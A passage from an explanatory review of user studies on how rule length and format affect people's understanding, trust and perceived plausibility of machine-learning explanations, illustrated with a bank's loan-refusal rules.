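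Complexity can still matter. The difference between two and three levels is small, since a reader has to check at most one more condition. The researchers also analysed accuracy rather than time, and the alien experiments found that complexity mainly slows people down. Still, the result shows that a developer may gain much less from shortening a tree by one level than from choosing a format that suits the data and the task.

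### Readers use only part of a rule

Before the main experiment, Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud as they used the explanations. Their comments help explain why counts predict so little. Some students roughly multiplied and added the weights but ignored the small ones. Others considered only whether a weight was positive or negative and whether the feature's value looked high or low. Someone who looks only at the two largest weights does about the same work with a list of six as with a list of three.

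People can also stop checking a rule early. For the bank's merged rule, an applicant with an income of 40,000 needs only one check, because the income condition fails. An applicant with a low income, a high debt, a long time in the job and no missed payments needs four. If 60% of applicants need one check, 20% need two, 10% need three and 10% need four, the average is 1.7 checks. If the engineer put the income condition last, the rule would still have four conditions, but most applicants would take longer to check.

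Research on decision trees supports this explanation. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (2016) reports a survey in which 69 people answered 98 questions about trees. How deep they had to look into the tree to answer a question mattered most, more than the tree's overall size and shape. One number for the tree can't describe every task, because a loan officer who asks "does this applicant get the loan?" may need only one branch, while an auditor who asks "can anyone with a missed payment get a loan?" needs the whole tree.

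An automated measure could take these differences into account, as a computer model of a reader built by Rawshan and colleagues does. The model allows about one second for each item read and two seconds for each mental calculation, and its memories fade with time. It then selects the strategy that best balances accuracy and speed. Across 12 combinations of data, format and visibility, the model's accuracy at predicting the AI's answers correlated at 0.91 with people's accuracy, and the typical gap was under two percentage points.

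The model is a much better basis for a proxy than a count of conditions because it includes the task, the data and the reader's likely strategy. But the researchers adjusted it to each participant's answers before comparing it with those same answers, so they would still have to test it on new readers and new rules.

### Lay readers and invented worlds

Nearly all these experiments tested lay people on unfamiliar or invented topics, for good reason. When Yuan and colleagues first tried rules about diabetes, participants could answer from intuition and hardly looked at the rules, so the researchers renamed the features after minerals and made up a disease. An experiment with loan officers and real lending rules would have the same problem.

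Experiments on invented subject matter also leave out the prior knowledge an expert would bring to a rule. The alien experiments gave people chunks they had never seen. A loan officer may have used "overcommitted" for years to mean low income combined with high debt. The version of the bank's policy that uses this word might be the fastest for her, since she doesn't need to look up the definition. Lage and colleagues suggest studying how familiar a concept is, and cite earlier work in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made rules faster to apply.

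The close agreement between the food and medicine experiments shows only that a change of wording made little difference to people who knew nothing about either kind of alien.

It is also hard to turn lay people into experts for the length of an experiment. *In the Heart of the Beholder* (Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, July 2026) describes an attempt to do this with logical proofs about magical objects and science fiction. Each of 95 participants watched a short video about one of the two subjects, covering about half the steps in the proof, and had no preparation for the other. The video made no significant difference to how long they took, how many steps they opened or how hard they found the task. The researchers repeated the study with seven people who knew some logic and interviewed them. Some said they had opened the steps covered by the video because they doubted what it had told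 them. Real experts presumably trust what they know, so this result is weak evidence about them.

The bank could test this directly with its own staff. It could give one group of officers a version that uses the name "overcommitted", an equal group a version that uses a made-up label such as "category H", and a third group the merged version, then compare their speed and accuracy on unexpected refusals.

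On the other hand, applicants may be less able to follow the rules than the participants were. Lage and colleagues kept 41% of the people they recruited, and Rawshan and colleagues excluded 300 people who failed a comprehension check. Excluding people makes sense in an experiment about what slows readers down, because some of them were rushing to get paid. But others may have tried and still been unable to follow the rules, and the bank has to send letters to people like them too.

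## Rule complexity and perceived understanding

A reader may get through a short rule faster than a long one without feeling that she understands it better. In the alien experiments, people rated longer rules as harder to use, but finishing quickly also raised their hourly pay. When people only read and judge rules or explanations, they don't always prefer the shorter version.

### Why shorter looks like the safe choice

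Some evidence favours simplicity. In *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026), participants chose between pairs of solutions to combinatorial problems, which ask for the best of a huge number of possible arrangements. They tended to prefer the simpler solution on each of three measures of complexity, one of which concerned visual order. When the two solutions were equally complex, participants chose the right-hand one about 45% of the time. When the right-hand one was one standard deviation more complex, that share fell by 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on the measure. The preference was modest, and it concerned solutions rather than explanations.

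In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026), 16 people used a slider to set how complex a language model's answers should be. When they lowered the complexity, all 16 wanted less jargon, 13 wanted less information and 12 wanted shorter text. Shortening answers without reducing jargon would therefore leave out a change that all 16 wanted.

Developers still often rely on length alone. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) presents a method that explains an image model with lists of concepts, and counts how many of the lists are short, on the grounds that shorter explanations are more accessible. The cut-off comes from an earlier study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, in which the largest group of participants preferred fewer than 16 concepts and accuracy was highest with at most eight. These results are a good reason not to show people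 40 concepts, but they don't establish that three concepts are clearer than five.

### When longer rules seem more plausible

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) tested whether people find shorter rules more plausible, not whether they find them clearer. The paper discusses two rules, from different learning methods, that differ greatly in length but identify poisonous mushrooms about equally well. One has a single condition, a foul smell, and covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms. The other has five conditions (a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring) and covers 2,192. Neither rule covers any edible mushrooms.

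The researchers made 158 pairs of rules, each with a shorter and a longer rule that covered similar numbers of cases. The rules were about mushrooms, traffic accidents in different countries, the quality of living in cities, and film ratings. Online participants said which rule in each pair was more plausible and how strongly they preferred it. The table shows Kendall's tau between the difference in length and the preference, where a positive value means that people tended to prefer the longer rule.

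| Subject | Pairs | Judgements | Tau | Tau after a test on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Quality of living | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 (not significant) | – |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 (not significant) | – |

People preferred the longer rules on two subjects and had no preference on the other two. The evidence against a general preference for short rules is fairly good, but the evidence that people prefer long ones is weaker, because the strongest result comes from only ten pairs, and the researchers treated the 250 judgements of those pairs as independent.

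The participants were asked about plausibility, so they may have found the short mushroom rule clearer and still thought it a poor reason. The researchers similarly note that "Tomorrow will be about as warm as today" is easy to understand but would disappoint anyone who wanted a weather forecast explained.

Fürnkranz and colleagues looked for psychological reasons for the preference. One is an error that Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated in 1983. Participants read about Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student, and 85% thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, because the longer description sounded more like her. She can't be, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

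Some readers may also misunderstand "and". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites people from both groups, not just the colleagues who are friends. A reader who takes "low income and high debt" the same way will think each extra condition makes the rule cover more people, when each one makes it cover fewer. To check this, the researchers gave new participants quiz questions in which one rule had conditions that couldn't both be true. The share who failed the quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities and shrank for mushrooms. Misreading "and" probably explains part of the preference, but the harder quiz may also have removed careless participants.

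One convincing condition can also be enough to make people prefer a rule, and longer rules have more chances to include one. When other participants rated how relevant each condition was, the highest rating in a rule predicted the preferences better than the average rating did (tau of 0.27 against −0.11 for mushrooms).

People also neglect how much evidence supports a rule. In one pair of film rules, the shorter was right for 52% of 995 films and the longer for 53% of 55 films. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points for the shorter rule and about 13 for the longer. When participants saw such numbers, they favoured rules with higher success rates (tau of 0.24) and ignored the number of films. Longer rules tend to fit fewer cases more closely, so ignoring the number of cases makes people more likely to prefer them. Fürnkranz and colleagues also suspected that people prefer rules that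 mention something they recognise, but their test found no significant link.

Rules of the same length can differ in plausibility. In earlier work by Paulheim, people trusted rules more when their conditions were related. For example, they found it plausible that a city offers a high quality of living if it is a European capital of culture and has many book publishers. The rule seemed less plausible when "many airlines founded there" replaced the publishers.

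### What specialists miss in a short rule

Fürnkranz and colleagues describe older studies with expert participants, though their own had none. In 1993, Kononenko found that medical experts rejected a decision tree's rules as too short. The doctors preferred a method that showed a weight for every attribute, sorted into evidence for and against. The two methods differed in format as well as length, so length may not have been the only reason.

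The complaint makes sense if the doctors wanted a description of the disease and not just a way to recognise it. Fürnkranz and colleagues illustrate the difference with elephants. A trunk is enough to recognise one, but a description would also mention its size, grey skin, tusks and big ears. In a 2003 study by Gamberger and Lavrač, medical experts found rules more plausible once the researchers had added supporting factors that were typical of the patients but not part of the rule. That helps a doctor who is learning about a group of patients. If the bank did the same in a refusal letter, the applicant would read reasons that played no part in the decision.

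A reader's prior knowledge may also matter. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) had 100 students compare models of different sizes. The students found the larger models more understandable for labour data, a topic they were expected to know, and the smaller ones more understandable for contact lenses. Allahyari and Lavesson suggest that extra steps help readers who can follow them and burden readers who can't. With only two topics, some other difference in the data could explain the result.

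### Understandable and detailed enough

The studies so far mostly asked about one quality. In *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations* (2024), Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues asked 280 online participants separately whether explanations of credit decisions were understandable and whether they were detailed enough. Each person saw one kind of explanation: a plain list of reasons, a counterfactual, or a deliberately complicated "even if" sentence about changes that would not affect the decision. Each explanation mentioned one to three features, such as the loan amount.

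| Features | Said it was understandable | Said it had enough detail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 75% | About 35% |
| 2 | Over 80% | About 50% |
| 3 | Slightly fewer than with two | About 60% |

The researchers call two features a sweet spot for understandability, but the pattern differed by kind of explanation. Plain lists became steadily more understandable up to three features, counterfactuals got similar ratings at every length, and "even if" sentences became less understandable from two features to three. Two is therefore a compromise, and a bank that uses plain lists would do better with three. The published percentages are also slightly inconsistent, because no combination of kind and length got much above 75%, so the overall figure for two features can't be over 80%. The results are preliminary, and the rising demand for detail is the more convincing finding.

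*EUCA* (2021), a study of what ordinary users want from explanations, found the same conflicting wishes among its participants. It concluded that rules quickly lose their appeal as they get longer, but one participant complained that a rule for identifying a bird was "just too broad" and could fit many other birds. The paper suggests showing the full rule and highlighting the conditions that apply to the case at hand.

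Opinions on rules can also be divided. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 lay people decide on loan applications with different kinds of help. In comments on the rules, 12 people said they were useful and easy to understand, and 12 said they were hard to understand or gave no reasoning. Participants rated counterfactuals as less understandable than feature lists. Decisions were somewhat more accurate with counterfactuals, but the result (p = 0.015) did not meet the study's strict threshold of 0.01.

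A simplification can help readers without their noticing. In the plant experiment by Saribatur and colleagues, clustering improved participants' accuracy but not their confidence. Participants did have some sense of how well they did, since their confidence averaged 80 out of 100 when they were right and 69 when they were wrong.

### One loan model in four forms

Shortening a rule can also change what it predicts. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) measured both this change and readers' reactions for a model that predicts which borrowers will default, using facts such as how much they have already repaid. The original equation multiplies 42 features, each raised to some power. A positive power means a higher value raises the risk, and a larger power means a stronger effect.

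The researchers removed the features with the smallest powers, leaving seven in the version they showed to readers. They then converted the shorter equation into three other forms.

| Form | What the reader sees | Precision-recall area | Faithfulness (tau) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full equation | 42 features with powers | 0.886 | 1 |
| Pruned equation | Interest received to the power 1.92, total payment to the power −1.77, and so on | 0.885 | 0.85 |
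| Directional rule | Predict default when interest received is high, total payment is low, and so on | 0.642 | 0.57 |
| Scorecard | Add 5, 5, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 points for the seven conditions and flag at 11 or more | 0.329 | 0.21 |
| Tally | Flag when at least six of the seven conditions hold | 0.300 | 0.20 |

The precision-recall area measures how well a model finds rare cases, here loan defaults, without raising many false alarms. A perfect model scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.10, the share of loans that default. Faithfulness is Kendall's tau between the simplified scores and those of the full equation. Both columns are averages over five repetitions.

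Fourteen people with a background in finance or risk and 20 AI researchers evaluated the last four forms for the loan model and a fraud-detection model. They didn't know how well the forms predicted. When asked how a stated condition affects the prediction, they answered correctly 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the form. On a five-point scale, they rated all three simplified forms easier to understand than the pruned equation.

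However, the comprehension question was easy. It tested whether readers knew that a low total payment raises the risk, but not whether they could work out a decision. If a borrower meets only the first four conditions, the scorecard gives 5 + 5 + 2 + 2 = 14 points and flags her, while the tally counts four conditions and doesn't flag her. The directional rule doesn't specify a decision for this case or define "high". The computer applies it by multiplying the features that should be high and dividing by those that should be low, which readers couldn't guess from the rule's wording.

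Finance professionals and AI researchers preferred different forms for practical use. Finance professionals chose the directional rule in 57% of their choices (16 of 28) and a scorecard or tally in 29%. AI researchers chose a scorecard or tally in 72% and the directional rule in 18%. Few people in either group wanted the equation. The difference between the groups is probably not just chance, but the groups were small, and participants stated preferences without making any decisions.

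Removing 35 features barely reduced the loan model's accuracy, so the full equation was needlessly long. Accuracy fell much more when the researchers then replaced exact amounts with "high" or "low". They always set the threshold at the median to isolate the effect of this step, and a scorecard with better thresholds should lose less. The directional rule kept the exact amounts and lost less accuracy, though its faithfulness varied widely between repetitions.

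A rule can also predict as well as the full equation without being faithful to it. On another set of credit data, the directional rule had a precision-recall area of 0.381 and the full equation 0.380, but tau between their rankings was only 0.74, meaning that the rule put roughly one in eight pairs of borrowers in the opposite order. If a bank made decisions with the equation but explained them with the rule, some people would get an explanation that didn't fit the decision.

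The fraud model contains a more worrying example. The customer's sex hardly matters in the equation, where it has a power of 0.01, compared with 0.56 for a count of shared internet addresses. But the tally flags a purchase only if all four of its conditions hold, including one on sex, so it can never flag customers of one sex. Anyone who read the tally as an account of the equation would think that sex was decisive.

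### Longer rules in prose

Rewriting a rule in prose can also make it easier to read. In *Rule2Text*, Shirvani-Mahdavi, Wingfield and colleagues (2025) had language models do this for rules from knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things. One rule, in a dense notation full of slashes and labels, becomes "Luxury resorts are in the high-end price range." Three trained raters with experience of logic scored the prose versions of 100 rules from 1 to 5 for clarity, meaning how easy they were to understand and how naturally they read.

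| Writer | Clarity, one condition | Clarity, two conditions | Perplexity, one condition | Perplexity, two conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, basic prompt | 4.35 | 3.99 | 34.1 | 26.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, detailed prompt | 4.43 | 4.17 | 34.1 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, detailed prompt | 4.62 | 4.51 | 41.0 | 26.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, detailed prompt | 4.76 | 4.68 | 30.0 | 25.6 |

The longer rules were less clear in every row, which is the best support here for the idea that length reduces perceived clarity. But the gap shrank from 0.36 with the weakest model to 0.08 with the strongest. The weakest model also made more mistakes on the longer rules, which may have made its prose more confusing. Much of the apparent loss of clarity from a second condition therefore came from how the model wrote about it. All three models are old, so current ones might close the gap completely for rules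 with two conditions, the most that any rule had.

The raters also found the longer rules slightly more logical (2.62 versus 2.50 out of 3). This fits the mushroom results, since a rule can become both harder to read and more sensible. Perplexity was misleading because it was always lower, and so supposedly better, for the longer rules.

The researchers then tested language models as judges of correctness but not of clarity, which they considered too subjective. In a longer paper with the same title, Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li (2025) report a rank correlation of 0.69 between the judge's and the raters' correctness scores. That correlation doesn't show whether the judge could have predicted the clarity ratings.

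### What a length penalty rewards

Many programs that learn rules from data use a length penalty, which subtracts something from a rule's score for every condition:

score = accuracy − λ × number of conditions

The developer chooses λ (lambda), the penalty subtracted for each condition in a rule, and readers have no influence on which rule the bank gets. Suppose a rule about income and debt matches 90% of the bank's past decisions, and a rule about income alone matches 85%. If λ is 0.04, the longer rule scores higher, 0.82 to 0.81. If λ is 0.06, the shorter rule scores higher, 0.79 to 0.78.

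The complexity penalty is well justified, but for prediction rather than understanding. Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that without the penalty, a program could write a separate rule for every past case. These rules would fit the records perfectly but be useless for the next applicant.

The complexity penalty is a poor measure of clarity because it treats every removed condition as an improvement. The rule "refuse everyone" has no conditions and so incurs no penalty, but nobody would accept it as an explanation. Plain lists of reasons became more understandable with a third feature, and the doctors in Kononenko's study thought short rules left too much out. The penalty also gives explanations of equal length the same score. The four loan forms all use the same seven features, yet people found the equation harder than the rest. Fürnkranz and colleagues borrow a joke from Munroe about directions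 that are short but awful to follow, in which the driver should take each left turn unless it leads to a highway with a prime number or a street that bears a president's name.

The effect of length can reverse depending on how dense the information is. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) analysed real conversations with AI systems for signs of misunderstanding, such as requests for clarification. In conversations about finance, longer answers went with fewer such requests when the information was sparse and more when it was dense. The two trends crossed at about 150 to 200 words, a figure that applies only to these data. People chose what to ask about, so answer length may not have caused the difference.

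Evidence from experts is too limited to set a better penalty for them. It consists mainly of doctors' reactions in 1993 and 2003 and comparisons by 14 finance professionals of forms with the same number of features. None of these studies had experts rate the clarity of one rule at several lengths. The bank could run that comparison with its own loan officers, using versions with two, three and four conditions in the same layout and wording. Until then, it can reasonably use length to rule out a 42-feature equation, but not to choose between a rule with two conditions and one with three.
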